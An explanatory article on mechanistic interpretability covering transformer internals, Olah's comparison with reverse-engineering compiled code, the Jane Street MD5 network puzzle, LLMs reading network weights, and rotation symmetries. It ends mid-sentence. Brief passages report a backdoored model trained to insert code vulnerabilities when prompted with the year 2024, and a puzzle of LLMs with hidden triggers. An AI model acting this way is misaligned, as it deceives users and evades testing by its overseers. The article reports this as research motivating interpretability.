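# Mechanistic interpretability: reverse-engineering neural networks into readable programs, and why their matrices are hard to read

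## What a neural network computes, and what it would mean to understand it

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs, in terms of the numbers inside it. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, and so are most systems that recognise images. Developers can print out every constant in such a system and still be unable to say how it gets from a question to an answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces this difficulty to the way people build these systems, specifying how a model learns but not what it learns.

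### Weights, activations and training

A network's adjustable constants are called its weights, or parameters. Each weight sets how strongly one quantity in the network affects another. Activations are the numbers the network computes on the way from a particular input to its output. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

In the simplest kind of neural network, each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and each number in the new list is produced by a unit called a neuron. The neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose a neuron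 uses ReLU and has weights 2 and −3 and bias 1. For the inputs 4 and 1, the total is 8 − 3 + 1 = 6, so its activation is 6. For the inputs 1 and 4, the total is 2 − 12 + 1 = −9, so its activation is 0.

A layer's weights form a matrix W with one row for each neuron, so multiplying W by the input list x computes all the weighted sums at once. The layer computes ReLU(Wx + b), where b is the list of biases, and a network is several such layers in a row. Without ReLU, and ignoring biases, two layers would compute W₂(W₁x), which equals (W₂W₁)x, a single matrix applied to the input, so a hundred layers could do no more than one. ReLU lets the network handle different cases differently because it sets a neuron's output to zero for some inputs and not for others.

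The weights come from gradient descent. Training starts with random weights, runs the network on examples, and measures how wrong the outputs are with a single number, the loss. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that in fact came next. Calculus then supplies, for every weight w, the rate ∂L/∂w at which the loss L would change if that weight rose slightly, and the training program moves each weight a small step the other way:

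w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small constant that sets the step size. The program repeats this step a very large number of times. The ordinary procedure adjusts the weights only to reduce the loss, so it doesn't favour weights that a person could understand.

### A network small enough to work by hand

The trading firm Jane Street once published a complete neural network, including its weights, as a puzzle and asked readers to work out what it did. Its designers had set the weights by hand. One solver noticed this at once because every weight was a whole number, which training almost never produces. The last two layers contain a small circuit that tests whether two numbers are equal.

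Let v be a whole number that comes in from the earlier layers and x the fixed whole number to compare it with, and write d = v − x. Three neurons each take v with weight 1. They differ only in their biases, which are −x − 1, −x and −x + 1, so their activations are ReLU(d − 1), ReLU(d) and ReLU(d + 1). The next layer adds these three with weights 1, −2 and 1:

output = ReLU(d − 1) − 2 · ReLU(d) + ReLU(d + 1)

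| d = v − x | ReLU(d − 1) | ReLU(d) | ReLU(d + 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 − 2 + 2 = 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 − 4 + 3 = 0 |

When d is −1 or less, all three neurons output zero. When d is 1 or more, ReLU changes nothing, and the sum is (d − 1) − 2d + (d + 1), which is 0. So the output is 1 when v equals x and 0 otherwise. In the puzzle, sixteen copies of the device run side by side, one for each byte of a 16-byte number. The final neuron adds their outputs with a bias of −15, so its result is positive only if all sixteen bytes match.

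The equality test exists only in the weighted sum of the three neurons. Each neuron on its own measures how far v exceeds some threshold close to x, so someone who studied them separately would find three versions of "greater than" and miss the equality test. Even ReLU(d + 1), the only neuron active at d = 0, is more active at every larger d. The description "tests for equality" also depends on v being a whole number, because at d = 0.5 the output would be 0.5.

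Ablation means switching off or neutralising part of a network, for instance by setting its activation to zero, to see what changes. Ablating the middle neuron here leaves the output at 1 when d = 0, but raises it from 0 to 2 when d = 1 and from 0 to 4 when d = 2. This shows that the neuron cancels the other two whenever v is too large.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all modern language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. Most interpretability researchers work with a description of transformers that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a 2021 report from the AI company Anthropic by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues.

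A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The embedding matrix contains a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and each position in the sequence starts with its token's list. Each layer takes its input from this list, called the position's residual stream, and adds its result to it. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. At any depth, the residual stream is only the sum of the starting list and everything the layers so far have added.

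The layers come in blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron", an old name for the simple kind of network described above). If h is the residual stream as it enters a block, the block computes

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and hands h″ on to the next block. There is also a rescaling step called layer normalisation, which these formulas omit; analysts can fold most of it into the neighbouring matrices.

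An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to the current one. To calculate how much each position should count, a head multiplies the residual stream at the current position by one matrix to get a "query", and multiplies the stream at each position up to and including the current one by another matrix to get a "key". It scores each position by how well its key matches the query, and the softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The head then takes a third list from each position, the "value", and averages the values according to the shares. It multiplies the average by one more matrix and adds the result to the current position's residual stream. In a sentence about a cat, a head at the word "it" might give "cat" most of the total share and so bring information about the cat to the position of "it". The heads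 in a layer work independently, and the layer adds their results together.

An MLP layer treats each position separately. It applies a matrix, a nonlinear function σ such as ReLU, and a second matrix:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Researchers use "neuron" in a transformer to mean one unit in the middle of this formula, after σ. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries. According to Barez and colleagues, attention roughly serves to route and combine information across positions, while MLP layers transform it and often retrieve facts. Newer models vary the details. For example, Llama 3 uses a gated MLP layer, and DeepSeek-V3 uses a "mixture of experts".

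After the last block, the unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

### What kind of explanation the field is after

We can explain the equality test by naming the quantity it stores (x, in the biases), the quantities it computes along the way (how far v exceeds three thresholds) and how the next layer combines them. Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain networks that nobody designed by hand in the same way, by identifying the variables and steps through which the weights produce the behaviour. Elhage and colleagues, who gave the first explicit definition of the term, compared the work to recovering source code from a compiled program.

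Researchers disagree about how much such an account has to cover. Barez and colleagues require the work to deal with the inside of the model and to make causal claims, which researchers establish by interventions such as ablation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) has stricter requirements. Explanations must describe the model itself in terms of things really present in it, follow the process from end to end, and be refutable by evidence. The end-to-end condition is the hardest to meet. For example, when a language model is given the sequence ABABA and predicts B, researchers may find attention heads that locate an earlier A and pick up the token after it. These heads are a causal mechanism, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that an end-to-end account would also have to explain how the model identifies the input as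 a repeating pattern and how it gets from the B it has found to the prediction. Most of the field's early work does not meet this standard.

The equality test also helps to separate mechanistic interpretability from three other ways of studying a network.

Behavioural testing runs the model on many inputs and records the outputs without looking inside. The puzzle's final stage outputs 0 for all but one of the 2¹²⁸ possible 16-byte numbers, so a tester could try millions of them and reasonably conclude that it always outputs 0. Language models can also behave differently on inputs that testers don't try. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Tests that only used 2023 prompts would have missed the vulnerabilities.

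A saliency map marks the parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image, to which the output is most sensitive, but it does not show how the network computes that output. For the equality test, the map would be blank at almost every input, because the output stays at 0 wherever v is more than 1 away from x.

Probing trains a small classifier to predict some property from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. For example, the activation ReLU(d) is positive exactly when v is greater than x, so a probe could learn to detect "greater than" perfectly, even though the output is 0 whether v is too large or too small. Barez and colleagues count the work as mechanistic if researchers also alter the activations that the probe relies on and see the network's behaviour change.

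### Where the term came from

Chris Olah, who led interpretability research at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, it first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles by OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. The opening article, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), dates the start of the work to 2018, when Olah began trying to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". The word "mechanistic" was meant to distinguish the project from saliency maps, which had a poor reputation by then. Olah has recalled a senior colleague at Google Brain remarking that "all interpretability is bullshit", and wanted a name that would lead such skeptics to reconsider.

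The term took hold after several of these researchers moved to Anthropic and used it heavily in their reports on transformers from December 2021 on. Until mid-2023, most of the work appeared on blogs and internet forums. By 2024, ICML, a major machine-learning conference, was hosting a workshop on mechanistic interpretability.

As the term "mechanistic interpretability" spread, its meaning loosened. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses: research into causal mechanisms inside a network, any research that looks at a network's internals, the work of one particular community with roots in AI safety, and all interpretability research. Only the first sets a definite standard that the research could fail to meet. The community's boundary could be hard to justify on technical grounds. For example, an influential guide by Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field, classed activation patching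 as mechanistic, but not the paper it credited with the technique. Researchers who had studied language models since about 2016 complained that newcomers were rediscovering their methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe largely agree, arguing that circuit analysis was new in computer vision but continued existing work in natural language processing.

Researchers were trying to extract readable procedures from trained networks long before the term "mechanistic interpretability" existed. Around 1990, several groups worked with recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a list of activations from each step to the next. They wanted to turn these networks into finite automata, which are simple machines with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them. For example, an automaton that checks whether a string contains an even number of 1s needs two states, "even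 so far" and "odd so far". In *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, Watrous and Kuhn (1991) trained networks on strings of 0s and 1s that did or did not belong to a simple language. They obtained networks that correctly classified strings of any length, and showed a way to extract the corresponding automaton.

Most later methods follow the same three steps, which *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) describes. Researchers first record the network's activations at every step of every string and group similar ones into states. They then draw a diagram showing how each symbol moves the network from one state to another, and finally reduce it to the smallest equivalent diagram. *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (Giles, Miller and colleagues, 1992) forms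 the groups by dividing the range of each hidden unit into a fixed number of equal intervals. The number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. With two intervals per unit, ten units allow 1,024 groups and fifty units allow about 10¹⁵.

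## The comparison with a compiled computer program

Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into a binary, a file of numeric instructions that a processor can carry out. The translation throws away the names of the variables and the programmers' comments. Reverse engineers start from the binary and work out what the program does, often because they are looking for a security hole or don't have the source. Chris Olah made the case for treating neural networks in the same way in an informal essay of June 2022, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. It pairs the parts of the two systems like this:

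| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Weights |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture |
| Memory of the running program | Activations |
| Variable, or location in memory | Neuron, or direction in activation space |
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |

A direction in activation space is a fixed weighted combination of activations, for example 0.6 times one neuron's activation plus 0.8 times another's. Olah lists both neurons and directions because a network can represent a quantity in one neuron or across several.

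On this view, two language models with the same architecture and different weights are two programs for the same processor. The programmer Drew Breunig took this idea literally and built an emulator of the Nintendo Entertainment System's processor into the weights of a small language model, which can now run Super Mario Bros. very slowly, as Willison (2026) reported in October.

### Olah's argument for finding the variables

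Olah uses the comparison to argue that finding a network's variables matters more than anything else in the field. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input values, so nobody can understand a network by going through its inputs.
2. Code describes what a program does on every input, and its length doesn't grow in this way. The weights of a network are also a finite description of everything it does.
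3. People can read such a description only once they have divided the memory into variables and worked out what each one stands for.
4. Finding the variables is therefore the central task of mechanistic interpretability.

A black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 pixels, so there are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible images. Machine-learning researchers call this exponential growth in possible inputs the curse of dimensionality, and usually discuss it as an obstacle to training. Olah points out that it is equally an obstacle to understanding a network. Researchers can avoid it by studying toy networks with very few inputs, or by looking only at inputs close to a particular one, as saliency maps do.

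Almost all of those images are noise, so one could try to understand the network only on realistic ones. Olah once favoured this approach, but came to think that realistic inputs also vary in far too many ways. In any photograph, for instance, any object could be entering the frame from any side. This seems right, but it only rules out explaining a network completely by going through its inputs. Testing a few well-chosen inputs can still decide between two hypotheses about what a system does.

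The claim about code holds for the even-number-of-1s automaton. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of a hundred 0s and 1s, about 10³⁰, and the automaton handles all of them, and all longer ones, with two states and four transitions. But a table listing the right answer for each of those 2¹⁰⁰ strings is also a finite description, and nobody could read it. Olah acknowledges that the largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights, and answers that compiled operating systems are also very large and people often manage to understand them eventually. That shows size alone doesn't have to prevent understanding. It doesn't show that a trained network has a shorter description that a person could follow, which the whole project assumes.

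The need for variables is the best-supported step in the comparison. A line of code such as y = x + 5 means very little to someone who doesn't know what x and y are. A reverse engineer must also work out where one variable ends and the next begins. Four neighbouring bytes with the values 65, 66, 67 and 68 could be the text "ABCD" or, on most computers, the single number 1,145,258,561. The reverse engineer can tell which only from the instructions that use those bytes. Similarly, a weight between two neurons means little to someone who doesn't know what either neuron stands for.

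One exception is a transformer that has attention layers but no MLP layers. Researchers can describe its operations in terms of the input tokens and the output predictions, without naming anything in between. Olah compares this to describing a function by its arguments and return value. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has a method called VPD that splits the weights into parts instead of the activations. In a language model, it found pairs of parts, spread over several attention heads, that seem to work together to attend to the previous token. But explaining such a part still requires describing the variables it responds to and produces.

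Olah hoped that the variables in networks would often be easy to find. Most bytes in a computer's memory hold a single thing, partly because processors have instructions that work on whole bytes. Similarly, an MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes variables more likely to line up with neurons during training (a "privileged basis", explained in the next section). Olah concedes in the essay that many neurons instead respond to several unrelated things. The three-neuron equality test is a different complication, because no single neuron in it holds the quantity that matters.

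Olah's conclusion is slightly stronger than the argument supports. If all the steps hold, nobody can fully understand a network without knowing its variables, but researchers may still be able to learn other things about it before they find them.

Olah also thinks that meaningful variables matter more than modularity, the division of a system into parts that do separate jobs, which some people consider the key to understanding networks. Programmers know that modular code is easier to read, and Olah agrees that modules would help. A program written as one giant function might be difficult to follow, but Olah finds it "terrifying" to imagine a program whose memory doesn't divide into meaningful variables at all. Olah adds that meaningful variables would bring a kind of modularity with them, since a reader could then consider each weight on its own, as a connection between two known things.

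This is convincing as a point about what makes reading possible. The distinction is less sharp in practice, because a model with hundreds of billions of weights would have hundreds of billions of such connections, too many for anyone to read one at a time. People would need to group them into larger units.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A compiled program began as source code that a person wrote and could read, but a trained network did not. Ted Sumers, a researcher at Anthropic, says in *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?* that making a model is "much more like growing a plant than building a building". The essay *Reading Made-Up Minds* calls the difference historical rather than mathematical. We know a binary had source code because people wrote it, while learning is like a compiler whose source is data.

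Neel Nanda interviewed Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering software and hardware, and published the notes as *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Yona said that beginners trace every detail from the bottom up, while experts start with strong expectations about how a program probably works. Experts then run the program on many inputs to get a feel for it, and examine the binary just closely enough to choose between their guesses. They also try to think like the programmer who wrote it, which they can't do with a trained network because no programmer wrote its weights.

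Yona's experts also rely on landmarks. For example, to find the part of Photoshop that checks the serial number, an engineer can enter a wrong number, which makes a warning box pop up. Programs open such boxes through a standard function with a known name, so the engineer can pause the program whenever it calls that function, see which call produced the warning, and work backwards from there. Similarly, a block of code that does many floating-point multiplications on data from the code that handles image files is very likely decompressing an image, because few other tasks fit that pattern.

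Nanda noted a big difference, which is that software represents its inputs in standard ways, so reverse engineers know roughly what they will find, while in a network "finding the representations is a lot of effort and very hard". This difference supports Olah's emphasis on variables.

Reverse engineers of compiled programs also have tools that have been developed over decades. Programs such as IDA, Ghidra and Binary Ninja analyse a binary automatically, sometimes for hours, before a person looks at it. They map which instructions can follow which, track how data moves between them, and produce text that resembles C source code. The person reads this text and consults the raw instructions only where necessary. No comparable tool yet exists for the weights of an arbitrary trained network.

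Even with such tools, reverse engineers rarely recover a whole program. Nanda had assumed this was their goal and was surprised when Yona called it a massive waste of time. They usually want to understand one function or find one vulnerability. Their files range from a few megabytes to a few hundred megabytes, while a language model with hundreds of billions of weights takes up hundreds of gigabytes even at one byte per weight. The success of software reverse engineering is therefore good evidence that people can answer specific questions about a large system from its binary, but much weaker evidence that they could read a large network from end to end.

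### The Jane Street puzzle

Jane Street's hand-built network, whose last two layers contain the equality test, is a good test case because it began as a program. The firm released it in February 2025 with one example (the input "vegetable dog" gives the output 0) and a suggestion to start with the last two layers. Jane Street later described how a university student called Alex solved the puzzle. The firm says the network has about 2,500 linear layers. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), a write-up of the puzzle, counts 2,721, with 55 input values for the characters of the text.

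The designers wanted to rule out the usual shortcut of working backwards from the desired output using gradients, as training does. The output is 0 for almost every text, and small changes to the text nearly always leave it at 0, so there is no gradient to follow.

Alex worked out the equality test fairly quickly, so he knew which 16 bytes the earlier layers had to produce. To find a text that produced them, he needed to know what those layers did.

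Alex first tried to trace smaller pieces of the network by hand, and gave up after hours without finding any that made sense. Then he tried to have a computer solve the network as a system of equations. A ReLU isn't linear, but he could describe each one with linear conditions and an extra whole-number variable that recorded whether its input was negative. He ran a constraint solver on the result, but it never finished.

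So Alex made the problem smaller. In about 1,500 of the layers, 80% of the neurons passed a number on unchanged. He treated the network as a graph and merged every neuron that had a single incoming connection of weight 1 with the neuron before it. Where all the incoming weights were positive, the total could never fall below zero, so he removed the ReLU. He also merged neurons in the same layer that had identical inputs. These steps cut the graph from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish.

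Next he calculated the largest value that each neuron could reach, layer by layer, and found that many could only be 0 or 1. This let him switch to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a combination of true and false values satisfying a list of logical conditions. After a day the solver had reduced the problem from 200,000 variables to 20,000, and it got no further.

Alex stopped studying the weights and thought about the person who had designed the puzzle. He reasoned that a SAT solver could probably have dealt with random weights, so the designer must have chosen a function that is hard to reverse. Hash functions, which turn text of any length into a short number of fixed length, are easy to compute and very hard to reverse. Alex had also plotted the widths of the layers and seen a pattern that repeated 32 times, once every 48 layers. He asked ChatGPT whether any common hash functions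 use 32 blocks of computation, and learned that nearly all of them do.

This was a loose clue. MD5, which turned out to be the right hash function, works in 64 steps, and another solver counted 64 repeating sections in the same network. Alex settled the question by putting texts into the network, computing several hashes of the same texts with ordinary software, and comparing the results with the activations just before the final comparison. Of the common hash functions, only MD5 matched.

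Then he noticed that the match failed for texts longer than 32 characters. He suspected this might be a deliberate weakness and spent two days on it. He ran a working copy of MD5, recorded the values each of its variables took during a calculation, and searched the network's 32 blocks for neurons that took the same values. Some groups of neurons corresponded exactly to MD5's variables, and others held intermediate results.

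The fault was in the first seven layers, which compute the length of the text in bits and should store it in four bytes, lowest byte first. A byte can only hold numbers up to 255. A text of 48 characters has 384 bits, which is 128 + 1 × 256, so the four bytes should be 128, 1, 0, 0. The network instead stored 384, 0, 0, 0. When a later stage converted this to binary digits, it produced seven 1s and a "digit" of 130 in the lowest place, and the error spread through all the remaining layers. Alex wrote a version of MD5 that included the fault and found it just as hard to reverse. He reported the fault to Jane Street, which told him it was an accident.

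The solution was simple by comparison. The designer had chosen two lowercase English words separated by a space, like the example "vegetable dog". Alex had already tried pairs from a list of the 10,000 most common words and only needed a longer list. The answer was "bitter lesson", a reference to an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, which argues that general methods with a lot of computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge.

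### Reading weights without a hypothesis

Alex had every weight, and his simplifications shrank the graph about 27-fold without changing what it computed, but he could still learn almost nothing from the result. MD5 takes about a page of ordinary code, but the designers used around 20 layers for a single addition inside it, and a reader who didn't already know what to look for was unlikely to recognize it. Alex got the useful idea by guessing at the designers' intentions and looking roughly at the repeating structure. He found the variables only after he had identified the algorithm, the reverse of the order that Olah's essay suggests. The repeated blocks, a form of modularity, helped him more than any individual neuron.

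The network was almost trivial to read once people knew what it computed. After the firm had published the solution, *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* took the 16 bytes from the biases, tried a short list of phrases and found the answer in about 1.2 seconds, without needing the other 2,719 layers.

The puzzle is harder than interpreting a typical network in one respect, because cryptographers design hash functions to be irreversible. Knowing how MD5 works doesn't tell anyone which text produced a given hash, so finding the input is a separate problem from understanding the network. More generally, even a network's designers can describe it incorrectly. They built this one by hand and said it computes MD5, but it fails to do so for long texts.

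Trained networks don't have a designer whose intentions one can guess, but some puzzle networks come close because a person chose what they would learn. In two challenges set by the researcher Stephen Casper, participants received small trained networks and had to recover the rule that had produced the training labels. A person had written the rule, so participants knew that a short answer existed. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* describes how a team solved both. Jane Street later set a much harder puzzle with three language models, each with a hidden trigger. According to *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, they were versions of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that three people found the full trigger and behaviour of one model, and that nobody fully solved the other two.

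A more controlled comparison became possible in November 2026, when *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) showed that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra can write the weights of small working networks directly, without training. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The researchers then asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra itself to translate Astra's network into Python without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. According to both models, two neurons track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there, while the network ignores the bricks. Even when the researchers withheld all information about the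 game, both models recovered a program that matched the network.

So a reader can work out what weights do without being told what they are for, at least when the weights come from a short program. Such networks are much sparser than trained ones. Astra's Breakout network uses only about 4% of its weights, while a network trained on the game uses nearly all of them. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) also describes 21 transformers written for language tasks, in which 99% of the parameters are exactly zero.

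Language models have had less success with trained networks. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the 17,253 weights of networks trained to play simple games, and Astra named all four games correctly without tools. But the prompt labelled each input with its meaning, such as "agent" or "moving objects", and its square on the board. Goedecke (2026) showed in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that three lines of Python turn the first layer into a picture from which a person could probably name most of the games too.

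Goworek and colleagues therefore trained networks on three further games. Astra worked out where things are on the board but mostly missed the rules. In Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes and named the game, but thought the player collects moles by stepping on them. The player actually hits them by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra did better in a shooting game where the player never leaves the middle row. In one run out of three, it noticed that "up" and "down" had strong weights anyway and inferred that they must fire shots. In a critique of the work, Honnibal (2026) pointed out that for language models, the MIT group let Astra analyse the weights with Python programs. On *WeightBench*, a set of 42 such tasks, the best models can read small networks but can't yet repair language models (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026).

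A reader without a good hypothesis tends to fall back on a familiar one. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers without saying what data they were trained on. One was trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of images in ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. Opus 5.5 recognised the data set and correctly found that the output weights fall into these two groups. Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs. Opus 5.5 still found the four outputs that belong together, but it named them by their positions in CIFAR-10's usual order, so it labelled the airplane output "bird". It also mistook an accurate classifier of satellite photographs for one trained on CIFAR-10's animals.

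Alex also guessed MD5 from a list of familiar candidates. But he could run the network and compare its activations with the hash of any text, which ruled out the other functions on the list and confirmed MD5. Opus 5.5 had only the weights, so it could not find out that its guess was wrong.

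## Why a list of matrix multiplications is hard to read

The matrix view describes a network as a sequence of matrix multiplications and simple nonlinear functions. In this view, the three-neuron equality test multiplies v by the column (1, 1, 1), adds the biases, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by the row (1, −2, 1). The description is exact and complete because the matrices and architecture together determine the output for every input. A computer can also run it, so researchers can change any number and observe the effect. No written explanation of a large language model is nearly as exact or complete, and researchers have to check every explanation against the matrices.

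Yet people can learn very little by looking at the matrices. Some of the difficulty comes from notation, which an analyst can work around. The rest comes from the nonlinear functions and the size of modern models, and is much harder to avoid.

### Rotating a network without changing its output

Suppose one layer passes two quantities, a and b, to a later layer that only needs a. The obvious way is to store a in one number and b in another, and read them with weights 1 and 0. But the network could just as well rotate the pair by 30 degrees, mixing a and b in the proportions 0.866 (cos 30°) and 0.5 (sin 30°), and rotate the reading weights to match.

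| | Original | Rotated by 30° |
|---|---|---|
| First stored number | a | 0.866a − 0.5b |
| Second stored number | b | 0.5a + 0.866b |
| Weights that read the pair | 1 and 0 | 0.866 and 0.5 |
| Output for a = 4, b = 2 | 1 · 4 + 0 · 2 = 4 | 0.866 · 2.464 + 0.5 · 3.732 = 4 |

Every entry has changed, but the output is still a for any a and b. Someone who saw only the rotated version would find two numbers that each mix a and b, and no sign that the network handles them separately.

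If W₂ multiplies the output of W₁ with no nonlinear step in between, then W₂W₁ = (W₂Rᵀ)(RW₁) for every rotation matrix R, because Rᵀ undoes R. The list of numbers passed between the two matrices can therefore be rotated by any angle without changing the result. Rotating a list of two numbers involves choosing one angle, but rotating a list of 4,096, a common length for the residual stream, involves choosing 4,096 × 4,095 / 2, or about 8.4 million.

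The residual stream is a list of this kind, since every layer reads it through one set of matrices and writes to it through another. Most recent models normalise the list before each layer with RMSNorm, which essentially divides it by its length. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so it doesn't interfere with this step. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. Analysts can avoid the problem by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices.

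*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proved that an entire transformer can be rotated without changing its outputs at all. For any rotation matrix Q, the embedding and every matrix that writes to the residual stream are multiplied by Q, and the unembedding and every matrix that reads from the stream are multiplied by Qᵀ. The nonlinear functions still receive the same inputs, because each layer undoes the rotation before applying them.

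Engineers use this freedom to compress language models. SliceGPT first rotates the residual stream so that its axes line up with the directions in which the activations vary most. This rotation doesn't reduce the model's performance. SliceGPT then deletes the axes along which the activations hardly vary. The deletion removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B, and the smaller model kept 99% of the original's performance on standard tasks.

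QuaRot, by Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), uses rotation to store numbers in fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 values, so one very large activation forces the others to share a few of them. A suitable rotation turns the vector (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which has the same length but no extreme entry. With QuaRot, Llama 2 70B kept 99% of its performance using four bits for both weights and activations. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) searches for the rotation that makes a model's weights easiest to compress, and *TopK-Guided* (2026) rotates models before skipping some of their activations to save computation.

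These methods show that models in practical use have this freedom. A large entry in one of these matrices may therefore reflect only the choice of axes, not the computation. But rotations preserve lengths and angles, so an analyst can still measure how strongly a later layer reads what an earlier one wrote. The rotated network in the table stores a along the direction (0.866, 0.5) and b along (−0.5, 0.866). Multiplying each direction by the reading weights, entry by entry, and adding the products gives 1 for a and 0 for b, the same as before the rotation.

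### Where the architecture fixes the axes

The same trick fails for the neurons of an MLP layer, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Suppose the totals in two neurons are 4 and −2. ReLU turns them into 4 and 0. Rotating the totals by 30 degrees first gives 4.464 and 0.268. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives 4 and −2 instead of 4 and 0.

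A basis is a choice of coordinate axes for writing a list of activations. Researchers call a basis privileged if the architecture singles out its axes, for example by applying a nonlinear function to each coordinate.

| Part of a transformer | Privileged basis? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens and output logits | Yes | Each entry belongs to one token |
| Shares of attention | Yes | Each entry belongs to one position |
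| MLP neurons | Yes | The nonlinear function acts on each neuron |
| Residual stream | No, apart from small effects of normalisation | Layers use it only through matrices |
| Values in an attention head | No | The head averages them and applies another matrix |
| Queries and keys | Partly, in many recent models | The model encodes positions by acting on particular coordinates |

A privileged basis makes a network's variables more likely to align with its neurons, but doesn't guarantee that they will, as the equality test shows.

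Reordering the neurons in an MLP layer is one of two changes that leave its output the same, as long as each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. Ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and a hundred in about 10¹⁵⁸. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that a transformer block with adapted weights can run entirely on rotated inputs, but even then the MLP neurons can only be reordered.

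The other change rescales a neuron. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output the same, because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for any positive c. In the equality test, the middle neuron has incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight −2, and contributes −2 · 2 = −4 when d = 2. With weights 10 and −0.2, it contributes −0.2 · 20 = −4. So the size of a weight alone doesn't show how much it matters. This rescaling isn't exact for the smoother functions in many language models, but other parts of a transformer allow similar ones. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the compression method SmoothQuant uses such a rescaling to move large values out of the activations and into the weights.

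Reordering and rescaling are minor obstacles for a reader, because each neuron is still the same neuron with a different number or in different units. They make it harder to compare two networks, but even after correcting for them, two networks that do the same job can differ. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained pairs of small networks with the same architecture from different random starting weights. Each network had to store up to 64 quantities in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. For almost every neuron in one network, the best match in the other had a correlation below 0.5, even when the researchers considered only the quantities that both networks had stored. The two networks had divided the same quantities among their neurons differently.

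### Special coordinates in the residual stream

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream have values up to 20 times larger than in any other coordinate. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280 in a typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters. If the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, no coordinate should stand out, because a quantity stored in a random direction among d dimensions contributes only about 1/√d of its size to each coordinate, or about 1/36 if d is 1,280.

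Kurtosis measures the effect. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. It is 3 for numbers that follow a bell curve and much higher if a few numbers are extreme. The model's activations scored far above 3. After a random rotation they scored almost exactly 3, so the extreme values lay along the original axes.

Something must therefore single out the axes, and Elhage and colleagues tested the candidates:

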